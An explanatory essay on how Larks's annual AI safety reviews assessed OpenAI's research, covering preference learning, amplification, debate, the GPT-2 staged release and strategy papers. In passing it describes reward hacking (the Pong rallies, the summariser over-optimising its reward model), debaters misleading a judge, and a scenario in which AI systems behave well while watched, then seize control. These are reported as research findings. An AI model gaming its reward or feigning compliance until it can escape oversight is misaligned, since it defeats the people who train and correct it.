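# How Larks' annual reviews judged OpenAI's safety research, 2016 to 2021

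## What the reviews were and how they judged organisations

Larks is the pseudonym of a donor who published a long review of AI safety research every December from 2016 to 2021. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns AI alignment, the problem of making them pursue what people intend. Larks worried mainly that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can, might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out where their money and effort will do the most good.

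By 2016 several charities and institutes were working on the risk, and donors had no easy way to choose between them. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had assessed one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but had not compared it with the alternatives. Larks wrote the reviews to compare these organisations, roughly as GiveWell does for global health charities or a securities analyst does for shares.

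Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded OpenAI in San Francisco about a year earlier, in December 2015, as a non-profit research company with a reported $1 billion in pledges and a plan to publish its work openly. Unlike most of the groups Larks covered, it intended to build AGI itself.

Larks disclosed few personal facts. Larks had a background in institutional investment and mentioned a new job at a hedge fund in the 2018 edition. Larks had also been an intern at MIRI in its early days, had volunteered briefly at the charity Giving What We Can, and had once applied for a job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In 2018 Larks reported having friends at ten of the organisations under review, including OpenAI, and no financial ties to any of them except as a donor.

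The 2018 disclosures also list ten organisations whose staff saw a draft of their own entry. Neither OpenAI nor Google's lab DeepMind is on that list or the 2019 one. As far as the disclosures show, OpenAI, unlike MIRI, had no chance to correct mistakes before publication.

### The six editions

| Edition | Published | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | December 2016 | First comparison of the organisations (its title carried the year 2017) |
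| 2017 | December 2017 | More attention to papers from outside the reviewed charities |
| 2018 | December 2018 | A finance note for most organisations and a common estimate of reserves |
| 2019 | December 2019 | A topic tag on each paper; a looser standard for reserves |
| 2020 | December 2020 | Citation counts from an outside database |
| 2021 | December 2021 | Last of the series |

In the 2016 review, Larks gave OpenAI three sentences and in one of them promised to write more next time. The 2017 review had no entry for OpenAI, and Larks discussed its researchers' work under the heading of other parties. OpenAI first got a proper entry in 2018, which covered its papers and then its finances.

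The 2019 review had nineteen tags, which Larks admitted choosing informally, that let readers search by subject instead of by organisation. The "Amplification" tag, for example, covered work on training an AI with the answers a person reaches by splitting a hard task into parts and using AI help on them. But Larks still made recommendations organisation by organisation.

### From a year's papers to a donation

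Larks began by collecting papers, and told a reader in 2018 that there was no great system for keeping up with them. The methods Larks described were checking organisations' and authors' websites, following citations backwards from recent papers and forwards from important ones, asking the organisations what was missing, reading a weekly newsletter by the Berkeley researcher Rohin Shah, and coming across papers on social media. Because the reviews came out before the year was over, each one also covered the weeks of the previous December that the last review had missed.

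In a typical entry, Larks explains a paper's idea in a few sentences and then gives an opinion, often admitting to not having understood parts of the paper. From 2018, Larks ended the entries on the papers they liked best with a stock line, "Overall I thought this was an excellent paper". In the first edition, Larks described judging papers by how much they added to what people already knew and whether somebody with no interest in safety would have written them anyway.

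The second question is how replaceable the work was, meaning how likely it is that someone else would have produced it. MIRI's abstract mathematics scored very well because Larks thought hardly anyone outside MIRI would attempt it. Safety work that a carmaker would need for self-driving cars scored badly. A good paper could therefore still give a donor little reason to fund the next one.

By 2020 Larks was filing each paper under the first author's organisation, reasoning that in most fields the first author does most of the work. If a researcher had two affiliations, Larks credited a group devoted to existential risk ahead of a university. Larks conceded that outside co-authors might be a good thing because they widen the field, in which case discounting shared papers would be a mistake. OpenAI's researchers often wrote with people elsewhere, so some of their work is listed under other organisations.

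Larks then compared each organisation's output with its budget. In 2016 MIRI spent about $1.75 million, FHI about $1.4 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small and prolific group, roughly $170,000. This comparison gives average cost-effectiveness, but there is no agreed unit for the output. GiveWell can count years of life and an investor can count profits, but nobody can measure how much a theorem lowers the risk of extinction. Larks relied on judgement and said so more than once, admitting to having "failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

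A donor needs to know the value of a marginal donation, meaning what one more gift would add to what the organisation would do anyway, and an average does not quite measure this. Open Philanthropy had tried to estimate it for MIRI by looking at papers from recent hires, on the theory that new money pays for new staff. Larks thought this was probably wrong, by analogy with investing. A company can buy growth to hide a weakening core business. Similarly, a research group can hire good people while its founders produce less, and looking only at the new hires' papers would miss that decline.

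Reserves were the other half of the financial question. Runway is how long an organisation's reserves would last at its planned spending, and Larks used it as a rough gauge of urgency. The 2018 calculation divided cash and promised grants by the next year's budget, after subtracting funding already committed. The 2019 version simply divided by the budget:

runway = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ next year's planned spending

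For MIRI in 2019, that meant $9.35 million divided by $6.8 million, or about 1.4 years. For Ought, a San Francisco non-profit testing ways to break up hard questions, it was $1.8 million divided by $2.5 million, or about 0.7 years, so by this measure Ought needed the money sooner.

In 2018 Larks gave little weight to charities' pleas for more than a year of runway, because idle cash could be paying for research and a charity that no longer has to persuade donors may drift. A commenter objected that a charity with one fundraising drive a year and twelve months of runway comes close to bankruptcy every year. Larks replied that eighteen months might be fairer, and the 2019 edition adopted that figure, one of the few visible cases of a reader's criticism changing the method.

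Fungibility could make all of these calculations wrong, because a gift marked for safety can free up other money and so may end up paying for something else. Larks' example in 2016 was the Global Priorities Project, a policy group that the Centre for Effective Altruism had absorbed. The Centre had once split its unrestricted donations in proportion to the restricted ones, which gave an earmarked gift some real effect. It had since dropped that policy, and Larks could no longer see how a donor would make sure the project benefited. The same problem arises wherever a safety team is part of a larger organisation.

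The last step was to choose where to donate. Larks wrote the decision in rot13, a simple cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "OpenAI" becomes "BcraNV". The cipher takes seconds to undo and was meant only to keep readers from seeing the decision before they had reached their own. In 2019 Larks strongly recommended that they wait. In 2016 the money went mainly to MIRI and FHI, with a smaller gift to GCRI. In 2018 Larks stopped giving to MIRI, after many years of support, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private. That year's money went to GCRI again and to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

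### What counted in an organisation's favour

Larks valued a track record over promise, and knew that this was hard on new groups. Larks again defended the approach with a comparison to finance. Start-ups first raise money from people who know them well, and turn to the public only later, when they have results that strangers can check. Larks thought young research groups should do the same. By 2019 Larks was contrasting this with funders around San Francisco who, in Larks's view, looked for a brilliant individual who "gets it". Larks feared that this sent too much money to good talkers and to the funders' own friends.

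Larks judged organisations rather than individual researchers, even though researchers move between them. In 2016 Larks considered paying talented people directly but rejected the idea, mainly because judging institutions keeps them accountable. A second argument was that if individual skill is all that matters, the same people will do the same work wherever they are employed, so it hardly matters which employer gets the donation. That holds only if all the possible employers are equally short of money, and OpenAI was not short of money.

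Larks gave far more weight to published papers than to public outreach. Outreach is hard to measure, and nobody can tell who caused a rise in interest in AI safety. Larks also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers, who respond to good technical work, and thought that campaigns aimed at the general public probably did net harm by turning safety into a fight between researchers and regulators. Among papers, Larks ranked technical results above surveys and introductions, because new theorems add to earlier ones while a new introduction tends to replace the last. Larks gave strategy papers less weight from 2018 because fewer of them were changing Larks's views.

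This preference meant that the reviews gave the most weight to the papers Larks was least sure how to assess. Larks pointed out in 2019 that non-experts find wordy papers much easier to assess than technical ones, but believed the technical ones were much more valuable.

Larks also gave less credit to safety work that makes AI more capable, a rule that bore directly on a company trying to build AGI. Larks reasoned that the danger comes from powerful AI arriving before anyone knows how to control it. As early as 2017, Larks was wary of papers that made current systems a little safer without addressing the larger problem, because they probably sped up the arrival of unsafe AI. Larks declined to name these papers. Capabilities research did get more credit if it steered other people towards kinds of AI that are easier to make safe, an exception that could favour a leading lab.

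The second rule was about openness. Larks thought there was a strong case that sharing progress towards AGI was harmful, and gave no positive value to programmes to "democratise AI". Democratising AI was close to OpenAI's founding idea. In 2016 Larks praised a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on the costs and benefits of open AI research, but added that people who wanted to set up "Open AI groups" might ignore it. A 2018 forum post argued that the gloomy conclusion about openness in a well-known model of an AI race followed only from a sudden jump built into the mathematics. Larks accepted the point and became less confident that openness was bad, but kept the rule on democratising AI.

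Secrecy also created a dilemma for donors, which Larks discussed at length in relation to MIRI and never claimed to have solved. If donors refuse to fund work they cannot read, they push researchers to publish dangerous ideas for money, but if they fund it on trust, they invite charlatans.

### Limits and reception

Larks wrote the reviews alongside a full-time job and relied mainly on public information. By 2019 much of the field's discussion took place in private documents that Larks mostly could not see. Larks generally did not check the proofs in papers and trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. Coverage was also uneven. In 2018 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, thanked Larks warmly and then listed fourteen publications from the period that the review had missed, though many of them had little to do with AI.

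A paper's absence from the reviews is also hard to interpret. Larks believed the field was producing a good deal of poor work and doubted that ignoring it was wise, but mostly ignored it anyway, because Larks disliked acting alone and, by 2019, admitted to disliking conflict. Organisations could also influence what appeared. FHI asked to be left out in 2017, and in 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had its section removed after publication. Where the reviews contain mostly praise, Larks may have withheld some criticism.

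The citation counts Larks added in 2020 might have offered a check on personal taste. They came from a database that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled, and Riedel had also helped review drafts of earlier editions. In summarising the counts, Larks ranks both MIRI and OpenAI third for technical safety research, which is either a tie or a mistake.

Readers still valued the series. One commenter noted in December 2017 that the first edition was tied for the most upvoted post in the forum's history. The 2018 edition won a forum prize, and the judges particularly praised its hidden conclusions and frank disclosures. Some readers complained that Larks was too quick to dismiss bias and discrimination in present-day AI, a subject Larks regarded as largely a political dispute.

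In the first edition, Larks wished that someone else would take on the job, and others later did parts of it. Tom Everitt and colleagues in Australia surveyed the literature on AGI safety in 2018, and Shah later reviewed the alignment research of 2018 and 2019. Larks recommended Shah's review to anyone who wanted to know what researchers were working on but wasn't planning to donate. Neither survey was meant to advise donors on where to give. Larks continued to do that until the sixth and last edition, in 2021.

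## OpenAI's technical safety papers and what Larks said of them

Most of the OpenAI safety papers that Larks praised are about how to train AI systems with a limited amount of human judgement. People often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to do, and they have no time to check everything it does. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote many of these papers, though both worked elsewhere when the first one appeared.

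### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five kinds of accident that machine-learning researchers could study with existing systems, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because cleaning is faster that way (a side effect), or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw out somebody's phone because nobody has time to answer questions about every object (a failure of oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or apply methods that work in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

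The paper contains no experiments, but it examines some obvious fixes and where they fail. If designers penalise the robot for any change to the room, it will also try to stop other people from changing the room. They could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

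The part on oversight led most directly to OpenAI's later work. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the program its reward only occasionally and training a second model to predict the rest. They proposed Atari games as an early test.

Larks thought "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was arguably the best paper of 2016 but was inconsistent about whose it was. The short entry on OpenAI gave it as an example of the company's good work. Further down, Larks described it as a collaboration between Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and Christiano, and concluded that it was not really linked to any organisation in the review. The second description is more accurate, and the first gave OpenAI too much credit. Three of the six authors were at Google Brain, and only John Schulman, whom Larks did not mention,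 was at OpenAI.

The high ranking is a little surprising, because Larks usually prefers new theorems to introductions. The best argument for it is influence. In 2017 Larks was pleased to see about 95 papers addressing the problems on the list, but after looking closely at one, on safe exploration, thought it owed a good deal to a different paper. In 2018 Larks added that poor papers might be inflating the citation count.

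The vocabulary has lasted, and "reward hacking" is still the usual term. The scheme, which sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, has had critics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases to look for what the original leaves out.

### Learning from human preferences

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tried out the idea of predicting rewards. The researchers, mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily specify or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot.

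The program starts out moving more or less at random. The software picks pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them. These choices train a reward model, which scores behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the program's policy, the rule it uses to pick each action, to get the highest total it can. The person keeps judging new clips as the behaviour changes, so the reward model keeps learning.

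The reward model turns its scores into a prediction about the person's choice:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(score of A) ÷ [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

A clip's score is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for each moment in it. If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the formula gives a 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, chance that the person chooses A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Choosing B changes the model more than choosing A, because the model gave B a lower probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

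On eight simulated-robot tasks, a program trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder, and the results were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the program did better than the standard method it was compared with. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

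These results have some weaknesses, since each result with human judges comes from a single run, and the authors themselves judged the backflips and two of the eight robot tasks. The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the authors collected all of it at the start, the program sometimes learned in Pong to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. It was exploiting a gap in the reward model, much like the robot that turns off its camera.

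Larks called this "possibly my favourite paper of the year", said the system worked much better than expected, and was glad to see OpenAI and DeepMind working together. Larks also described it as an application of Christiano's ideas about bootstrapping, in which people train an AI that trains another AI, and so on. The experiments stop well short of that, because a person trains a reward model that trains a policy, but nothing in the system helps the person judge work that is too hard to judge unaided.

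Larks' view that the paper was important is also in some tension with Larks' rule of giving less credit to safety work that makes AI more capable. A method for training behaviour that nobody can specify makes AI more useful as well as easier to direct. Larks did not discuss whether the rule applied here, though in 2021 Larks complained that OpenAI's paper on a code-writing model looked like capabilities research. OpenAI later used the method for training hard-to-specify behaviour to turn its language models into ChatGPT, and it became a standard part of training chatbots. Larks was right that the paper was important, but the method's success makes it harder to avoid asking whether the rule should have applied to it.

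### Amplification

A person comparing two clips has to be able to tell which is better. This is easy when the clips show a backflip, but judging something like a plan for a national transport system is much harder. *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, proposed a solution to this problem.

A person splits a hard question into easier ones, the AI answers those, and the person combines its answers into an answer to the original question. The AI then learns to produce that final answer directly. The improved AI can give better help in the next round, so the questions can be harder. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and takes over most of that work.

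The experiments used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. Another task was to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. Eight repetitions are the same as four followed by four more, so the question can be split in two. A short program, rather than a person, did the splitting. The system did about as well as a model trained directly on the correct answers, though it learned somewhat more slowly, and it never saw the correct answers to the hard questions.

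Larks called the paper excellent and "clearly a very important paper", but wanted an example with a human in the loop. Larks was right to ask for this, because everyone already knew how to split the five tasks in the experiments. The results show that the training loop works when a good way of splitting exists, but not whether people can split up the questions they care about.

That was one of the main points disputed in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 post in which MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out his objections and Christiano replied between the paragraphs. In Larks' summary, Yudkowsky thought that most ways of combining AI systems would not preserve alignment, that finding one that did would be about as hard as solving the whole problem, and that any loss of alignment would grow with each round. He also thought that some problems need long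 sequential thought, which extra helpers can't replace, and that the scheme would be far too slow because it would need so much human input.

Yudkowsky's argument about combining systems is that good people who each carry out one small step of a procedure may not know what the whole procedure is doing, so their goodness can't guide it. Christiano answered that he did not assume a system of aligned parts would be aligned. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such optimisation, combine them without introducing it, and repeat.

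On sequential thought, Yudkowsky imagined agents who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He could not see how any number of them would invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were running a program that none of them understood. Christiano suggested finding simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and testing them.

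They also discussed AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Christiano used as a model for amplification. It searches ahead for good moves and trains a network to predict what the search will find, which makes the next search stronger. Yudkowsky pointed out that the win or loss at the end of each game corrects AlphaGo's training, and that amplification has no such outside score. Christiano accepted that his method could do no better than a person given unlimited time to think, but expected such a person to reach good enough answers.

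Larks found the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano interesting but not very clear, and summarised only Yudkowsky's side. The 2018 review did not mention that Christiano agreed the difficulties were real, or that he thought MIRI's own approach faced most of them too.

Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, provided some evidence from human participants. In 2019 Larks reported that Ought had found that splitting up questions produced enormous trees of sub-questions, and had moved on to the easier task of checking existing answers. A year later Ought published tests on opinions about film reviews, using trees that went only two layers below the main question, and Larks did not find the results encouraging. Larks did not fault Ought for this, because negative results are useful in Larks' view. The results do count against the optimistic view of amplification, but Larks did not revisit the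 2018 verdict in later editions.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried a different way of helping the judge in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems give competing answers to a question, then take turns making short statements. A person picks the more truthful and useful one as the winner. If one system recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports already, because each system has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out.

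The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a liar will usually lose, and systems that train by playing against each other should learn to tell the truth.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters claimed different digits, one of them correctly, and took turns revealing pixels to support their claims. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when it saw six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

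Larks called the idea "very clever" and the paper excellent, and compared the setup to a trial in which two brilliant legal teams argue before a simple but trustworthy jury. Larks wrote that the systems will be honest, and won't even try anything else, as long as lies are easier to refute than to tell. The experiment supports this less than the jump in accuracy suggests. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, so all the evidence the judge saw was true. The judge was also a program, without a human juror's weaknesses.

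In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that debate might fail because of human judges' biases and limited patience. They proposed that researchers test this before AI systems could argue well, by having people play the debaters as well as the judge. Larks agreed that alignment needs a better understanding of humans, but wanted more projects that social scientists could take up. This seems a little harsh, since Irving and Askell did outline several experiments, including debates between experts in front of a lay judge. Larks also complained that the case for social scientists is broader than debate. That criticism holds up better, because nearly all of the experiments were about debate.

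OpenAI then ran debates between people. In 2020 Larks summarised a report by Beth Barnes and Christiano on the problems they found, including debaters winning by exploiting ambiguous words or by controlling how the judge saw the question. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules in response, for example adding a form of cross-examination that forces debaters to be consistent. Larks particularly liked that they described the failed versions as well as the final one.

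The 2021 edition covers a problem the researchers could not fix. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. The judge then has no good reason to side with the honest debater. Larks had always expected this difficulty in theory, and said the new finding was that such arguments could turn up quite often. That undermines the condition Larks had attached to the 2018 praise, though Larks did not revisit the earlier verdict. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a new version of the game to address the problem. Under certain assumptions about how stable the arguments are, it lets an honest debater win without needing far more computing power than the opponent.

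### Human feedback on language

*Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020) applied the 2017 method to writing. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. People preferred these summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

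Larks' account of this paper is favourable and mostly accurate. Larks noticed that OpenAI had paid for better feedback than usual by hiring contractors at an hourly rate, and that the model had learned to write longer summaries because its judges preferred them. Length explains part of the improvement but not most of it. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, people still preferred their largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Larks was wrong to say that the model's summaries of newspaper articles also beat the human ones on average. Stiennon and colleagues described them as nearly as good, which was still notable for a model with no special training on news.

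Larks also picked out the test most relevant to safety, which was how far one can train a model to score higher on the reward model before its summaries get worse. Up to a point, people liked the summaries more as the scores rose. Beyond that, the scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, so the weakness seen in Pong remained three years later.

In 2021 Larks gave *Curve Circuits* the highest praise for any OpenAI paper. In it, Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out how part of an image-recognition network detects curves, then rebuilt that part by hand from their own description of it. Larks thought the work was excellent and gave far more understanding of a neural network than one could expect, but wondered whether images were an unusually easy case.

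Larks gave OpenAI's work on summarising whole books one sentence in the same edition. Jeff Wu and colleagues had trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the full book. People gave feedback at every level and could judge each step without reading the whole book. The results matched human summaries for only about 5% of the books. Still, the work applied amplification with people in the loop to a task that mattered to them. Larks had asked for this in 2018 but did not mention the connection.

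## GPT-2's staged release and OpenAI's work on strategy

The models that OpenAI trained to summarise text belonged to a line of general-purpose language models. OpenAI tried a new way of publishing with an early one, GPT-2. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in a text by training on eight million web pages. Given a prompt, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

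AI researchers usually shared their trained models. OpenAI departed from this practice with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for producing text with it. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

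In May the company adopted the name "staged release" for publishing a model in steps, smaller versions first, while watching for misuse.

| 2019 | Version published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Gave selected partners the two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the release and a model-sharing agreement |
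| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

By August, a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real ones from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as a propagandist would, so the survey tested a human and a model working together. OpenAI also reported talking to more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2.

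In November, readers in another Cornell survey gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the August version. OpenAI counted the small difference as a reason to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had meanwhile shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadism and other causes. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but most of the posts it flags could still be written by people. If one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts, about five out of six flagged posts are human-written.

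OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This is weak evidence about whether withholding the model had been necessary, because few people had had access to the full version until then. The lack of observed misuse might mean that the model was harmless or that the delay had worked.

### The copies and the critics

In June 2019 a student, Connor Leahy, announced that he had trained a copy of the full model and planned to publish it. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes training it for about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips that was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Researchers from OpenAI and MIRI persuaded him to keep the copy private. Onlookers disagreed about what had changed his mind. One suspected that attention from prominent people had mattered more than their arguments, while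 another pointed out that Leahy had published his reasons first, which gave others a chance to respond to them.

Larks found the outcome "surprisingly heartening", but wondered whether Leahy had only partly replicated GPT-2. The doubt was justified, since Leahy reported in his *Addendum* that his model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's, despite matching it in most technical details.

Two master's students with no experience of language modelling published a copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2* they argued that a great many people could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tools for countering machine-written text. The 2019 edition mentions only a copy that stayed private, which makes voluntary restraint look more successful than it was.

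According to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision. Many said the model was nothing special and that the company was after publicity. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar, quoted by the technology site Packt Hub, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science.

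Hugh Zhang had a better argument, which Dynamically Typed's *Should OpenAI open-source their impressive new language model?* summarised and supported. He reasoned that doctored photographs do less damage now that everybody knows about Photoshop than they did when only the powerful could make them, as in Stalin's propaganda. Publishing GPT-2 would make people similarly wary of text, whereas if it were kept secret, only states and organisations able to build their own version would have such a tool.

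OpenAI had expected others to copy GPT-2, but argued that withholding it would limit how many groups could publish a copy at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. Giving partners the larger versions also partly addressed the complaint about reproducibility. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company against the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

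The copies of GPT-2 made by students weakened both arguments. Zhang was wrong that secrecy would leave the model to states and organisations, and OpenAI could hope to gain only months of delay.

Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement, later compared the problem to that of a trader, who can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

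### What Larks thought of the release

Larks called the staged release a "noble effort" to get researchers talking about when to publish models, but had the impression that many people thought OpenAI was just grandstanding. Larks doubted that GPT-2 could do much harm, but gave no argument for this and followed it with a joke about a GPT-2 program almost taking over the discussion site LessWrong.

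Praising the caution while doubting the danger is consistent if the main benefit was practice, since a lab can learn how to hold back a model while mistakes still do little harm. Larks came close to saying this in 2021, describing the delay as a way to let people adapt to the "perceived risks" and to make such delays normal for future technologies.

Larks also took an interest in the critics' comparison with computer security, where researchers normally publish the flaws they find after a delay. Many people thought AI labs should do likewise. In the 2020 edition, Larks welcomed a paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that questioned the analogy, since a software company can often fix a flaw quickly but nobody can fix the public's readiness to believe a fake.

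Larks was never mainly worried about misuse by spammers and propagandists. In 2018 Larks reviewed a long report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI researchers helped write. Larks thought it introduced the threats well but hardly touched on existential risk, and expected it to be useful mainly for building credibility.

Larks' standing view that openness about AGI is probably harmful is based more on concerns about racing. Bostrom (2016) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing code and scientific results could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives, until no leading project could take safety measures that slowed it down without falling behind. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* similarly argued that OpenAI, by sharing its results, was making it easier to set up rivals to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety.

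The staged release did very little about this. A spammer needs the trained model, but a rival lab mainly needs the ideas, and OpenAI had published those in February. By August the chip company Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was still withholding. On Larks' view of openness, then, OpenAI had withheld the model when the ideas mattered more. Larks does not distinguish between the two in the 2019 edition. In the next two editions, Larks notes that OpenAI had dropped its plan to publish everything and become much more selective, but does not say whether the change was enough.

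### The Charter and the strategy papers

OpenAI had given notice of this change in its 2018 Charter, which set out the values it meant to follow in building AGI. The company wrote that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and Larks compared this to MIRI's move towards secrecy. Larks thought the Charter contained what one would want, including a duty to humanity and a commitment to benefit everyone.

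Larks was most interested in OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a promise is meant to reduce the pressure to cut corners in a close race, and Larks called it "very sensible". But it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival's values are good enough, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

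Larks found a legal problem with the clause three years later, while reviewing a paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield on competition law. Hua and Belfield argued that helping a rival in this way might break the European Union's ban on anti-competitive agreements, especially if it happened late in the race and between market leaders. Larks agreed, and was more pessimistic than they were about persuading a hostile regulator. Larks suggested that a company might avoid the EU altogether, lobby for weaker antitrust law, or count on enforcement being too slow to matter.

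*AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the computing power used in the best-known AI systems had been doubling every three to four months, or growing eight- to sixteenfold a year. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for computer chips, gives a doubling about every two years, or roughly 1.4-fold growth a year. Larks attributed the difference to specialised chips and to companies spending a lot more money.

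Larks thought the paper mattered for predicting when AGI would arrive. It also bears on whether there will be a "hardware overhang", meaning a stock of computers that a new method could use at once, which might make progress very sudden. In the same edition, Larks summarised Ryan Carey's estimate that rising costs would end the trend within three and a half to ten years. Growth did slow, and the research group Epoch AI has since put it at roughly four to five times a year for the largest models.

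Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways that AI could go badly wrong without the sudden, self-improving machine of the classic story. In the first, AI systems get better at pursuing measurable goals, and these goals drift away from what people want. For example, a police force might cut reported crime without making anyone safer. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence. They behave well while people can stop them, then turn on people when some disaster makes that impossible.

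Larks found the post insightful and urged readers to look at the comments too. The gradual scenario is a large-scale version of what happened when OpenAI trained its summarising model too hard on the reward model's scores. In 2020 Larks also reviewed Sam Clarke's attempt to explain how such a situation could become permanent. Larks thought the argument was plausible but found many of the historical examples too simple.

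Larks was less convinced by *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), in which Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the desired outcomes and contract with a few private companies to regulate AI developers and write the detailed rules. Larks compared this to the auditing of public companies' accounts, and could see why private regulators might adapt faster than civil servants.

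One of Larks' doubts was that the scheme would probably need to be in place before governments began regulating AI themselves, since they rarely give up powers they already have. The more serious doubt was that AGI might quickly make the chosen outcomes and measurements irrelevant. This seems right, because a government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but it can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a regulator of AGI was any good.

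### GPT-3 and later models

Larks called GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, one of the company's biggest achievements. In Larks' summary, a large enough model gains "something like general purpose intelligence" and can learn a new task from a few examples, as a person can. Larks also praised the GPT-3 paper's discussion of misuse, and sided with the writer Gwern Branwen against Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the model.

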